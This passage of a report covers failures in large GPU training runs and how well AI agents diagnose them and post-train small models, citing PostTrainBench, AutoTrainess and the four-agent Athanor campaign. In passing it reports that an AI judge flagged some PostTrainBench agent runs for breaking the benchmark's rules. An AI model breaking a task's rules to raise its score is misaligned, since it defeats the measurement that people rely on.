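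*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the cluster-management software company Lablup, gives enough detail to estimate how much compute a crash wastes. It describes a 504-GPU cluster run jointly by five companies, one of which, Upstage, used it to train Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters. For most of the run, the job saved a checkpoint every 2.2 hours, and loading one took a median of 31 minutes. A crash at a random moment would therefore waste about 1.1 hours of training plus the loading time, or nearly 800 GPU-hours across the 480 GPUs in use.

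The simplest failure is a GPU or a link that dies. NVIDIA's driver usually logs a numeric code, and anyone can look up how to respond. Code 79 means the GPU has dropped off the machine's internal bus, so the operator reboots the machine. Code 94 means a memory error that the hardware kept from spreading, so restarting the program is enough. But only 10 of the 21 failures that Lablup examined came with a code that identified the machine and the moment. One GPU corrected its own memory errors for 55 days, at a growing rate and without any error code, until its machine could no longer detect it. NVIDIA advises that operators can ignore corrected errors.

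Operators often act before they know the cause of a failure. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a system that removes a machine immediately if the signal clearly points to it. If training crashes with no obvious cause, the system suspends the job and runs checks. The reasoning is that idle GPUs cost more than occasionally removing a healthy machine.

A hang is harder to trace. Training stops, nothing reports an error, and thousands of GPUs wait for one another. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta traces hangs with a program that doesn't use a language model. The program records which collective operations each GPU has joined, works out which operations are blocking the job, and finds the GPUs in those operations that the others are waiting for. The team deliberately caused about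 1,500 hangs in jobs of several hundred GPUs, and the program identified the faulty server in 97.8% of them.

A slow machine slows the job without stopping it. Microsoft AI lost hours to similar slowdowns. Every GPU looks busy, but the slow one spends the least time in collective operations because it reaches them last and never has to wait. Lablup's operators had no record of speed at each step, so they noticed slow machines only by comparing one session with another. Three of their 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators left a machine out of a job.

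Sometimes a GPU computes a wrong number and carries on, which engineers call silent data corruption. The loss may turn into an invalid value, or the model may suddenly do worse on a test. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two while it trained Gemini. At Meta, 37 such interruptions in one recurring job came from seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, engineers found that 32 adjacent parameters, out of two trillion, had jumped by more than ten million, and they used the parameters' position in the model to identify the server that held them. Meta now also runs identical training on single servers and looks for any whose results differ. This check relies on training being exactly repeatable, a property Microsoft AI also built into its pretraining.

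In the last kind of failure, the loss diverges even though the hardware may be healthy. *SIGMA* (2025), a Microsoft Research report on training with a new type of AI chip, lists three such episodes. The team took four days to trace one to a numerical bug in the software, 11 days to trace another to two badly chosen settings, and 14 days to trace the third to the starting values of some parameters. The third also wasted 15 days of training. Such instability can build up unnoticed for tens of thousands of steps. The team says the design flaw behind one example does not cause trouble in smaller models.

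The Microsoft researchers later found an early sign of collapse. In healthy models with many experts, the average size of the expert parameters tends to grow from the early layers to the late ones, but in a model heading for collapse it dips in the middle layers. By watching for this dip, they caught a later problem at step 6,000 instead of step 30,000. A reader of the paper can now copy the check, but the researchers had to compare a collapsed model with several healthy ones to discover it.

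### How many GPUs it takes to see a failure

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives the best-known count of interruptions in a large training job. Over 54 days of training a 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,384 GPUs, the job stopped 466 times. Of these stops, 47 were planned, and the other 419 came on average once every 3.1 hours. Meta attributes about 78% of the unplanned stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty GPUs caused the most, 148, which is 35% of 419, although Meta's table gives 30.1%.

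The 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs work out to about one for every 2,111 GPU-days. If the rate per GPU stays the same, a job on 8,192 GPUs, as at Microsoft AI, would be interrupted about every 6.2 hours, and a job on 32 GPUs about every 66 days. The four-GPU, 12-hour tasks that agents have done well on use two GPU-days each, so roughly one attempt in a thousand would be interrupted.

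The rate varies, as other operators' records show. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports figures for the open model BLOOM and for Meta's OPT, whose engineers published their daily logbook. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a 65-billion-parameter model from a smaller open project, and *TrainMover* (2024) cites a figure for 1,024-GPU jobs at Meta.

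| Job | GPUs or similar chips | Recorded interruptions a week | Llama 3 rate would predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 1 to 2 (GPU failures only) | 1.3 |
| LLM360 K2 | 480 | about 1 (hardware only) | 1.6 |
| Solar Open | 504 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| OPT | 992 | more than 20 | 3.3 |
| Meta, 1,024-GPU job | 1,024 | 21 | 3.4 |
| SIGMA, first months on new chips | 1,440 or more | about 63 | 4.8 |
| Meta, later job | about 32,000 | about 64 | 106 |

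The prediction fits the three jobs of around 400 to 500 GPUs, but it is six times too low for OPT and the 1,024-GPU job, and about 13 times too low for the new chips. Meta's later job did better than predicted, partly because the company had learned to isolate faulty GPUs aggressively. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance recorded over 44,000 failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs. That is a hundred times what the Llama 3 rate would give, so ByteDance must be counting events that other teams ignore. Even at OPT's rate, a 32-GPU job would be interrupted only about once every 11 days.

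Estimates for the largest clusters are less certain. Salpekar and colleagues say that a 100,000-GPU job fails every 18 minutes. But they report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for the 32,000-GPU job, and at that rate a 100,000-GPU job would fail about every 50 minutes if each server holds eight GPUs. At the Llama 3 rate, it would fail every 30 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues don't explain the difference. If a job fails every 18 minutes and takes 10 minutes to restart, it spends only 44% of its time training. Their method raises this to 80% by letting the healthy part of the cluster continue while the failed part recovers.

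The right settings also depend on the size of the job. A standard approximation for the best time between checkpoints is T = √(2CM), where C is the time a save takes and M is the average time between failures. If a save takes one minute, a job that fails every 3.1 hours should save about every 19 minutes, while a job that fails every 66 days should save about every seven hours. A setting that works well on a small cluster would waste a lot of computing time on a large one.

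Some problems appear only on large clusters. When Upstage and its partners tested Solar Open's training on two to four machines, they found no major problem. On 60 machines, loading the data took more than eight hours instead of a few minutes. The training program's logs showed only that it was late, and each machine's storage traffic looked ordinary. The companies put measurements from the program, the scheduler, the network and the storage on one timeline, and found that the program's large reads were reaching the storage system as so many small ones that they overwhelmed the part that keeps track of files. After they split the files differently and changed some storage settings, loading took under eight minutes. Testing on four machines would not have warned an engineer or an AI agent about this problem.

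### Recovery without an engineer

Most interruptions to a training run no longer need an expert when they happen. During 54 days of Llama 3 training, Meta's engineers had to step in significantly only three times. Meta built its own automation for this, but smaller teams can build simple versions. LLM360 kept four spare machines alongside the 60 in use, and when one failed, it swapped in a spare and relaunched from the latest checkpoint. The team behind Salamandra, a family of smaller models, resubmitted every interrupted run by hand, but the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) notes that ordinary queueing software can do this.

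Automatic restarts fail when the cause of the original failure is still there. For example, a job that needs 60 machines will fail on every retry if fewer than 60 healthy ones remain. Someone has to notice this and either find another machine or shrink the job. Lablup's system retried a failed job about every 11 minutes, and in a small sample, 4 of 12 series of retries ended in a successful run, compared with 12.5% for manual recovery.

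Better automation can still bring large gains. On Microsoft's new chips, the share of hardware failures resolved without human help rose from 43% in March 2025 to 98% in July, and the average time to resume a job fell from 2.5 hours to about 10 minutes. The share had already reached 88% in April, when the team introduced rule-based detection, so most of the improvement came from conventional software.

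Reinforcement learning needs its own kind of recovery because the model works through long tasks, running commands and changing files. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Belayer* that small faults add up. When they made 0.5% of steps fail, about 9% of task attempts were affected, as expected if an attempt takes around 19 steps. A fault can also teach the model something false. In one example, the model treated an artificial out-of-memory error in a command's output as part of the problem it was solving and went looking for a memory bug.

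Belayer handles two kinds of failure. If the program that generates the model's responses crashes, a standby copy takes over. It reuses the model's parameters, which are still in GPU memory, but rebuilds the data for each unfinished request because the crash may have left it half-written. Recovery is up to 42 times faster than a cold start. If the sandbox where the model runs its commands fails, Belayer restores the sandbox's files and running programs and the model's conversation from the same point, so that they match. It makes these copies while the model is generating its next response, when the sandbox is idle. Recovery from sandbox failures is 1.5 to 3.5 times faster.

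A user turns the system on with a few configuration changes, so the package supplies skill that the operator would otherwise need. The tests covered models of four to 32 billion parameters. The system acts only on failures that have already been detected, and it does not handle silent data corruption, which took up days of Meta engineers' time.

### What agents add

Agents would be most useful on the failures that no rule covers. No published benchmark seems to test agents on a live training cluster. The cluster task in SINGULARITY-BENCH, which Opus 5.5 did well on, involves serving models to users, not training them. The available evidence therefore comes from operators who have used agents on their own clusters and from tests on other kinds of distributed software.

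Microsoft's system on the new chips is the most detailed example from operators. When a job slows down for an unknown reason, one agent suggests a cause, such as the network. Another writes code to compare each machine with its neighbours and with its own past performance, and a third judges whether the evidence singles out one machine or the search should continue. The system then removes the suspected machine and checks whether the job speeds up. This check makes the process safe to automate, because it quickly exposes a wrong diagnosis, which does little harm. Microsoft gives no separate accuracy figure for the agents.

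The same team also asked language models why training speed kept fluctuating, and reports learning of two causes from the answers. Python's automatic memory clean-up was running at different times on different machines, and the operating system was clearing out leftover data from earlier jobs. Once the team fixed both, average speed rose from 85% to 98% of its peak. The models gave experienced engineers knowledge they lacked, but those engineers had already measured the fluctuation and could test the suggestions.

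Other operators are at an earlier stage. *ARGUS* (2026), which describes monitoring on clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, reports that agents cut average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to a few in preliminary trials, though engineers still confirm the root cause. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that a model read the few hundred lines around an error and decide whether the hardware or the user's code caused it, since restarting a job won't fix a bug in its code. That distinction matters for beginners because users' own mistakes were the second most common cause of failure, after hardware, in *L4* (2025), a study of 428 failed training jobs.

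Two benchmarks from 2026 test how well agents debug distributed systems in general, such as databases and messaging software that run on many machines. *DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 60 old bugs from 13 open-source systems. The agent receives the code and a description of the symptom, has 30 minutes to repair the bug, and passes if a hidden test succeeds. The team then repeated the exercise, also giving the agent one to three short files of debugging notes, such as log extracts, crash records and pointers to suspicious code. The table gives results for the 31 hardest bugs, which involve the timing of events across several processes.

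| Model | Symptom only | With debugging notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.6% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 45.2% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.9% | 58.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.3% | 38.7% |
| GLM 5 | 29.0% | 45.2% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 19.4% | 38.7% |
| GLM 4.7 | 9.7% | 48.4% |
| GPT OSS (120B) | 6.5% | 29.0% |

Six of these models score within seven percentage points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, a common test of fixing ordinary software, but differ by 42 points here, so skill at everyday coding is a poor guide to skill at this. The notes raised the average from 31% to 50% and helped the weaker models most, which is encouraging for people who can't afford the best one. But someone has to choose the relevant evidence, which is much of the skill of diagnosis. Accurate notes can also mislead. In one case they included the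 fact that a disk had grown past 512 megabytes. Opus 4.6 linked this to a default limit in the storage code and spent 45 of its 205 steps there, but the real fault was a stuck thread in the code that copies data between machines.

*DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests diagnosis without repair and includes newer models. Its 120 bugs come from 11 systems, including Ray, which is also common in reinforcement-learning software. The agent reads an incident report and the code, then names the blocks of code responsible. Coverage is the share of the responsible code that the agent names. A bug counts as unstable if coverage varied by more than 20 points between attempts.

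| Model | Coverage of files | Coverage of blocks | Named blocks that were right | Unstable bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.1% | 72.6% | 46.0% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.5% | 71.8% | 49.0% | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.2% | 70.0% | 37.3% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 66.6% | 41.6% | 19% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 79.9% | 63.2% | 42.7% | 21% |
| MiMo v2.5 Pro | 80.5% | 62.0% | 40.2% | 18% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 79.2% | 62.0% | 49.2% | 28% |
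| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.4% | 59.2% | 34.6% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.7% | 50.8% | 54.5% | 22% |
| o4-mini | 64.2% | 42.1% | 37.3% | 28% |

The agents usually find the right part of the program, but about half of the code that even the best ones flag is not at fault. When the bug report names the faulty function but includes no usable crash record, GPT-6 Astra finds 94.8% of the responsible code. That falls to 65.6% when the report gives neither a crash record nor any hint of where to look, which is closer to the situation with a stalled training job.

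Jiang and colleagues call the recurring failure "tunnel vision", in which agents settle early on a plausible explanation and rarely reopen the search. In the 124 runs the team could analyse, the agent's final diagnosis blamed files other than the first two it had opened only 21% of the time. Small early choices can decide the outcome. On one bug, the runs that succeeded searched a machine's log for the word "Exception", while those that failed read particular lines or searched for entries about a process mentioned in the bug report, and missed the error. Experienced engineers learn early on to run searches like that, but an inexperienced one supervising the agent would not know it had skipped a step.

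Neither benchmark includes broken GPUs, slow links or clusters of thousands of machines, and DDBench runs each bug inside a single container on one computer. Faults in a training job may be easier to find, because every healthy GPU does nearly the same work and one that behaves differently stands out. The programs at Meta and Microsoft rely on this. But debugging is also harder because an agent can't rerun a 10,000-GPU job to test a hunch.

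### Writing the know-how down for an agent

A team can give an agent some of its engineers' knowledge by writing instruction files that the agent loads before it starts work. NVIDIA describes an example on its developer site, in which a person types goals in plain English and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 runs reinforcement learning on NVIDIA's training software. The agent took 40 to 60 minutes to install the software and complete a first training step. Later the person asked for a task in which a model counts coloured stars in a picture. The agent built the task and trained a two-billion-parameter model on it, raising the model's accuracy from 25.0% to 96.9%.

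NVIDIA observes that the agent doesn't automatically know local conventions, such as where to keep checkpoints and which measurements to trust, or remember what it was trying to do before a long session was interrupted. Its engineers therefore wrote three files. The first covers where to put large files on the rented machine, how to keep the code tidy and how to handle passwords. The second has the agent record its goals, decisions and progress so that it can reload them after a disconnection. The third sets out the experiment loop, in which the agent measures a baseline, keeps each idea in a separate branch of the code, logs every attempt and follows rules about when to stop.

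NVIDIA says that the files encode "institutional knowledge". Most of it is what Collins called relational knowledge, which a colleague could tell a newcomer but might forget to mention. Once an expert writes it down, anybody's agent can use it. However, NVIDIA is describing its own products and did not run the same work without the files, so nobody can tell how much they contributed. The demonstration also used a single GPU, so no machine could fall behind the others, and the files don't cover what to do if one does.

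Files for a large cluster could hold rules such as looking for the GPU that waits least, checking whether the middle layers are shrinking, and not trusting a storage test on four machines. Microsoft's system already creates similar rules by itself. After its agents have isolated a new kind of fault, another agent writes a detection rule, tests it against past data and adds it to a shared store. The next occurrence then needs no investigation, but every rule described here still began with a failure on someone's cluster.

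### Who has the failures to learn from

Most new experience with interruptions goes to the few companies that train the largest models, which gain it as a by-product. At Llama 3's interruption rate, and assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, a team pays for about $100,000 of computing per interruption. Most interruptions are routine. Meta's engineers had to intervene three times in 54 days, which at that price would be around $14 million of computing per intervention.

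Several things weaken this advantage. Companies publish some of what they learn, and Microsoft has released the source code of its system. A team can also create failures instead of waiting for them, as Meta did with its 1,500 hangs and the Belayer team did with its sandbox faults, both on far fewer GPUs than a frontier run uses. Created failures could be used to train or test an agent on known faults. They would not have included the storage flood that appeared only at 60 machines, because nobody knew to simulate it.

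A newcomer can also hire experienced help. Upstage diagnosed its storage problem with the storage vendor, the chip maker, a cloud operator and Lablup, all looking at the same measurements. A group that rents a well-run cluster gets some of this help along with the GPUs, but a group that has to buy its own machines quietly, or use unfamiliar chips, does not.

How much of this skill a group needs depends on the size and novelty of its run. A run on a few hundred proven GPUs would have one or two faults a week, and spare machines and a restart script would handle many of them. An established recipe also helps, as it did for the Llama 3 team, which saw few loss spikes and never had to correct a diverging model. The failures that took skilled people days or weeks to explain came mostly from very large runs, new chips or untested designs, where an agent also has the least past experience to draw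 on.

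## Choosing data and methods after pretraining

A team that starts from a small open-weight base model avoids most of the faults that stop large runs, because post-training such a model takes a few GPUs for hours or days. The team still has to choose the training examples, the methods and the order in which to apply them. An agent gets less feedback on these choices than on any others in the recipe.

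### Why post-training is a craft

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Someone has to decide what share of the examples should be maths, code, conversation or tool use, and how long the answers should be. A change that improves one ability can damage another. Each later stage trains the model that the previous stage produced, so a method that helps one model may do nothing for another. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the work in *Athanor* as hill climbing in the dark, guided by a noisy score.

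Reinforcement learning also requires choosing rewards and practice problems. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each problem and a program scores them, for example 1 if correct and 0 if not. Each answer's advantage, before rescaling, is its score minus the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so a correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. An engineer therefore needs problems that the model solves some of the time, and has to replace them as it improves. The engineer also needs a scoring program that can read the formats the model uses, because a correct answer it can't read scores zero, and training can then make that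 answer less likely.

Feedback on post-training choices is slow. Engineers can compare pretraining runs by their loss on the same text, but the stages of post-training optimise different kinds of loss, so engineers have to run a recipe and test the resulting model to judge it. In the Athanor experiment, a typical GRPO job took 1.6 hours and a full evaluation another 26 minutes. The scores are also noisy. When agents re-tested 23 of their best models, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones in 19 cases, by as much as 1.1 points. A researcher who keeps the model with the best single score is therefore partly selecting for luck. Late in a project, most real improvements are under a point, so the noise can be larger than the gain.

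### Ten hours on one GPU

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this work themselves. In each run, an agent had to improve one of four small base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, on one of seven tests. It had ten hours, one H100 GPU and internet access, but no starter code, data or settings. An AI judge flagged some runs for breaking the rules, and the team gave those runs the base model's original score.

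The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained base models and 51.1% for the versions their developers post-trained and released. The table breaks these averages down by test and includes a simpler alternative to training, which is to put a few solved examples in the base model's prompt.

| Test (% score) | Base model | Base model shown examples | Opus 4.6's models | Official releases |
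|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

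Each test's weight is one divided by the gap between its official and base scores, so the tests on which developers gained least count most. Competition maths, with a gap of 27.5 points, counts about three times as much as function calling, with a gap of 83.5.

As in the mid-training task of SINGULARITY-BENCH, much of the early gain comes from getting the model to answer in a form that the test accepts, and examples in the prompt do much of that. If function calling is left out and the weights of the other six tests stay the same, Opus 4.6's models average 18.9% and the base models given examples average 19.4%. On those six tests, ten hours of training therefore improved results very little compared with a few lines of prompt.

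Function calling is an exception. The model has to turn a request into a correctly written command for another program, and examples in the prompt hardly helped. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on this test, while Google's own release scored 67%. It also raised SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's release, which had been trained for tool use. Google was building a general assistant, while the agent could spend all ten hours on one narrow skill, so the result doesn't mean the agent is the better engineer. But a person who wants a small model for one such task may not need a general assistant.

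Rank and colleagues also print a shortened log of one run, in which Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B to write short programs. The agent listed its tasks, checked the time and the GPU, and tested the base model, which solved none of 20 problems. It searched the web for a suitable dataset and wrote a training script that filtered out any example resembling a test problem. It then started training on 203,178 examples, with two passes through the data.

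The command timed out after 5 hours and 43 minutes, when the training run was 38% done and had nine hours to go. The agent saw that it had 3 hours and 57 minutes left and cut the data to 20,000 examples and one pass. That run finished, but the testing software failed because a configuration file was missing. The agent worked out that Gemma 3 needs this file because it also handles images, downloaded it, and measured a score of 28.7%. With 48 minutes left, it trained again on 30,000 examples and reached 37.3%. The whole attempt cost $4.62 in model fees.

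The agent recovered competently, and someone new to training might have been stuck on the missing file for an afternoon. But it had to recover only because it made an elementary mistake, which lost it more than half of its time. It didn't run a short trial to estimate the training time, as experienced engineers do by habit. At the speed in the log, 100 training steps took under four minutes, so a trial would have shown that the full run needed about 15 hours.

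Agents also chose from a narrow range of methods. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, and only Claude models used GRPO, always as a second stage. Opus 4.6 used it in 3% of tasks and Sonnet 4.6 in 33%. Most agents wrote several versions of the same script, changing the data and settings each time. Many stopped early. In trials with a 20-hour limit, agents often finished in under ten hours.

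Reinforcement learning can work well when the task suits it. In *Agent^2 RL-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark of agents doing this kind of training, one agent raised a model's score on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, from 5.97 to 93.28. It used supervised fine-tuning first, then GRPO with the model playing the game live. On a test of answering questions by searching, agents raised scores by 2.75 points, which was within the noise. Changing the model that drove the agent, while keeping the same harness, increased the gain on interactive tasks from almost nothing to 78 points.

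The PostTrainBench scores in the table date from March 2026 and are already old. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged 9.9%, so the best score more than doubled in about six months. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page plots the public leaderboard scores and records the harness used for each. The harness can change the score substantially, as when GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own harness but 7.7%, almost the same as with no training, in an open-source one.

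### Giving agents an experienced engineer's habits

If agents fail because they skip routine checks, people could write the checks down for them. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) did this for PostTrainBench in *AutoTrainess*, with instructions covering data, training, evaluation and record-keeping. Before formatting any data, the agent has to read the scoring script to see what form of answer the test expects. It must use one fixed training program and make a small trial run before a large one, which would have caught the 15-hour mistake. After each evaluation, it saves 15 randomly chosen answers and decides whether the main problem lies in the data, the training or the test setup. It then logs what it did, why, and what it will try next. Most of these instructions, like those in NVIDIA's files, are relational knowledge.

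With these instructions, GPT-5.4 in the Codex harness rose from 23.2% to 26.9%. In an open-source harness, DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 12.1% to 19.6%, almost the same as GPT-5.4's 19.7% in that harness without the instructions. Written experience seems to help weaker agents most, though a much smaller agent model still performed poorly.

The gain for GPT-5.4 is less certain. Rank and colleagues had measured the same model in Codex at 20.2%, three points below the starting score that Yu and colleagues found. Yu and colleagues used an H20, a chip with much less computing power than the H100, so their starting score should if anything have been lower. The two measurements of this agent therefore differ by almost as much as the instructions reportedly added. Removing one part of the instructions also had an odd effect. On one of the four base models, the agent scored 32.6% with all the instructions,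 26.7% with none, and 20.2% with everything except the training instructions. Either the parts depend heavily on one another or a single score can be off by several points.

The best of these results is only a little over half of the official releases' 51.1%. But these agents had just ten hours on one GPU, and agents with more time and newer models have since done much better.

### Four agents for 104 hours

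Athanor is a system that researchers at ByteDance and three American universities built for longer experiments. In the campaign they published in October 2026, four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, each with an eight-GPU server, worked together for 104 hours on Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with four billion parameters. The agents were told to raise its average score as far as possible on six visible tests, which covered mathematics, logic, code, knowledge, instruction following and ALFWorld. They had to produce one model that did all six, whereas agents in PostTrainBench train a specialized model for each test.

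The agents could use public datasets, problems they generated and answers from their own models, but couldn't call or download a stronger model. After the campaign, the researchers scored the result on a second, held-out suite of six tests that measured the same abilities with different questions. The agents didn't know this suite existed.

The table shows the best score among the final model's ancestors. The official Qwen model in the last row is the July 2025 release that answers without a long reasoning phase.

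| Stage | What the agents did | Score on the visible tests |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Took the base model as supplied | 16.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trained once through 369,000 to 602,000 examples each | 49.7 |
| GRPO | Rewarded correct answers, with a change to how the model generates them | 61.7 |
| Merging | Averaged several agents' models, then exaggerated the result | 65.5 |
| Self-distillation | Trained models on their own shortest correct answers and averaged again | 66.1 |
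| Official Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | For comparison | 66.4 |

Within the first hour, each agent had put together its own mixture of examples for all six abilities. The fine-tuned models scored between 46.8 and 49.7, compared with 36.4 when the researchers ran the supplied starter code unchanged.

The change to GRPO is the campaign's best example of diagnosis. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. It can sample, drawing a token at random according to those probabilities, or it can be greedy and always take the most likely one. Once a greedy model has repeated a phrase, the most likely continuation may be to repeat it again, and so on until the model reaches the length limit. The campaign's scoring program used greedy answers on five of the six tests.

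Agent 3 looked at every answer that its fine-tuned model had failed to finish. On logic, 238 of the 292 unfinished answers were repetition loops, and on code 331 of 351 were. On mathematics only 46 of 486 were loops, so most of those answers were simply too long. The agent started GRPO, and after 25 steps the loops were as common as before. It counted an unfinished answer as a loop if its last 6,000 characters compressed to under 15% of their size. GRPO trains on sampled answers, which rarely loop, so the training data almost never contained the fault that lowered the test score.

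The agent then rewrote the step that generates answers so that each answer had a one-in-four chance of being greedy. A greedy answer that looped scored zero, and whenever a sampled answer to the same problem scored higher, training pushed the model away from looping. After 20 steps, loops on a small validation set fell from 86 to 18. The next full score was 57.3, up from 49.7, but the agent had also rebuilt its set of practice problems, so the new step doesn't account for the whole gain. The other three agents copied the idea within six hours.

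To diagnose the problem, the agent had to read the answers as well as the scores, notice that training and testing generated text differently, and find the right few lines in the training software. Nobody told it to do any of this, although the researchers had made it easy by returning every scored answer to the agents.

Merging needs no training. Models trained from the same base can often be combined by averaging their corresponding parameters. Agent 4's weighted average of three agents' models scored 63.3. Agent 3 then moved the merged model further from the base, using the formula new = base + f × (merged − base). With f = 1.2, a parameter that was 0.50 in the base and 0.60 in the merged model becomes 0.62. As f rose from 1.0 to 1.2, the logic score rose from 56.4 to 63.0, but the knowledge score began to fall above f = 1.1. Agent 4 applied this idea to later models and scored 65.5.

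In the last stage, the agents had the merged model answer each training problem four times, kept the shortest correct answer and trained the model on those answers. The first round added one point, and later rounds added at most 0.2. A final average of two agents' models scored 66.1.

Every stage used known methods, and the starter code already included fine-tuning, GRPO and merging. The agents chose the data, the order and the settings, and wrote the new generation step and the self-distillation programs. The campaign cost about $11,800, of which $10,800 was GPU time at rental prices and $1,074 was the agents' model fees. The score passed 60 after about $2,400 of spending, and the last six points cost about $8,000.

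### What the average hides

On the held-out suite, under the campaign's answer-length limits, the base model scored 8.7, the agents' model 46.7 and the official Qwen model 48.0. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the base and official models. The unchanged starter code scored 20.4, closing 30% of the gap. This is the strongest evidence that the agents improved the model's abilities and didn't just tune it to the visible questions.

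The researchers then repeated the measurement with longer output limits and the same sampling method for every model. They added Qwen's reasoning model, Thinking-2507, whose long chains of thought had often hit the earlier limits.

| Held-out test | Base model | Agents' model | Official instruct model | Official reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.3 | 33.3 | 42.5 | 60.5 |
| Logic | 10.3 | 62.5 | 77.7 | 92.0 |
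| Code | 14.7 | 37.9 | 33.6 | 55.1 |
| Knowledge | 12.7 | 43.3 | 36.5 | 49.6 |
| Instruction following | 13.0 | 37.6 | 30.3 | 46.5 |
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | 0.0 | 74.7 | 66.8 | 74.1 |
| Average | 9.2 | 48.2 | 47.9 | 63.0 |

The agents' average is level with the instruct model's. Their model scores nine points lower on mathematics and 15 lower on logic, but makes up the difference on the other four tests. Part of that gain comes from ALFWorld, because the agents trained their models on recordings of expert play. Without ALFWorld, the averages in the table would be 42.9 for the agents and 44.1 for the instruct model. Under the campaign's own limits, the gap without ALFWorld is wider, at 4.2 points.

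Thinking-2507 is arguably a better comparison than the instruct model, because the agents trained mostly on worked reasoning and their model also reasons at length before it answers. Their model trails Thinking-2507 by 15 points on average and by 27 on mathematics. However, the agents worked under length limits at which Thinking-2507 itself scored only 41.0, so they had no reason to aim for the kind of model that does best when the limits are looser.

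More rounds of the same recipe wouldn't have closed the gap. On logic, the agents' model rarely solved the large puzzles, and self-distillation can only teach a model from answers it already gets right. Late in the campaign, Agent 1 checked whether its models' samples included any short correct solutions to large puzzles. Of the 157 five-by-five puzzles the models had solved at least once, only three had a correct solution of under 8,000 tokens. Agent 1 dropped the idea of training on these solutions before using any GPU time on it, which was good judgement. Agent 3 had meanwhile limited its practice puzzles to at most 16 cells, so its logic training leaned towards easier puzzles.

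According to Zhou and colleagues, Qwen has described building its small models by distillation from its own larger ones. This got around the problem because the larger models could supply answers that a small model would never find on its own.

### How the agents chose their data

The agents inspected their data, each displaying between 30 and 70 excerpts from candidate datasets in the first six hours. They threw out collections with answers longer than the test allowed and dropped 1,093 instruction examples that the reward program couldn't score. They also repaired a duplicate filter that had marked every puzzle as a copy of another. When Agent 2 trained a model on 6,900 solutions written by a puzzle-solving program, the model's logic score fell from about 49 to 27. The agent read the model's answers, concluded that the model was copying the style of the solutions while asserting steps without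 justifying them, and discarded the data.

The agents rarely checked whether the answers in the data were correct. One agent noted that some of the reference answers looked "like noise" and planned a filter to remove them, but never ran it. A program that converted data to the training format marked solutions as verified without comparing them with the expected answers. These failures show a lack of diligence more than a lack of knowledge, since the agents could easily have written the check. In reinforcement learning, a wrong reference answer is worse than an ugly format because the reward program then penalizes correct answers.

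The choice of sources was narrower still. The agents looked at 43 of the 447 available datasets and used 27. All four picked the same public collection of reasoning examples, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, within the first hour, and it made up 76% to 87% of the public data in each agent's first mixture. None of them tested it against another source with everything else equal, so although it may well have been an excellent choice, the campaign can't show that it was the best one.

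Agent 3 noticed the problem at hour 36 and trained a second family of models on different data, hoping that merging unlike models would work better. The new family stayed near 55 while the team's best model was near 62, and merging the two lowered the logic score, so the agent dropped it after about ten hours. The comparison was not really fair, because the main family had already been refined and merged for a day. In the last two days, the agents added no new training data to the models that led to the final one. They merged closely related models and trained them on the models' own answers, and the gains shrank.

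Zhou and colleagues attribute the agents' similar choices to their common starting point. Four copies of one model have the same background knowledge, so they have the same first idea. They also cite an analysis of PostTrainBench runs in which agents rarely changed strategy from one training attempt to the next. A team of people would probably have argued about the data. Microsoft AI's engineers did a second large run to compare their two mixtures. The Athanor agents had enough GPUs for a comparison at their own scale but used them to refine their first choice. That is a sensible way to raise a score by the end of the week, but it does little to show which data works.

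### What people had built first

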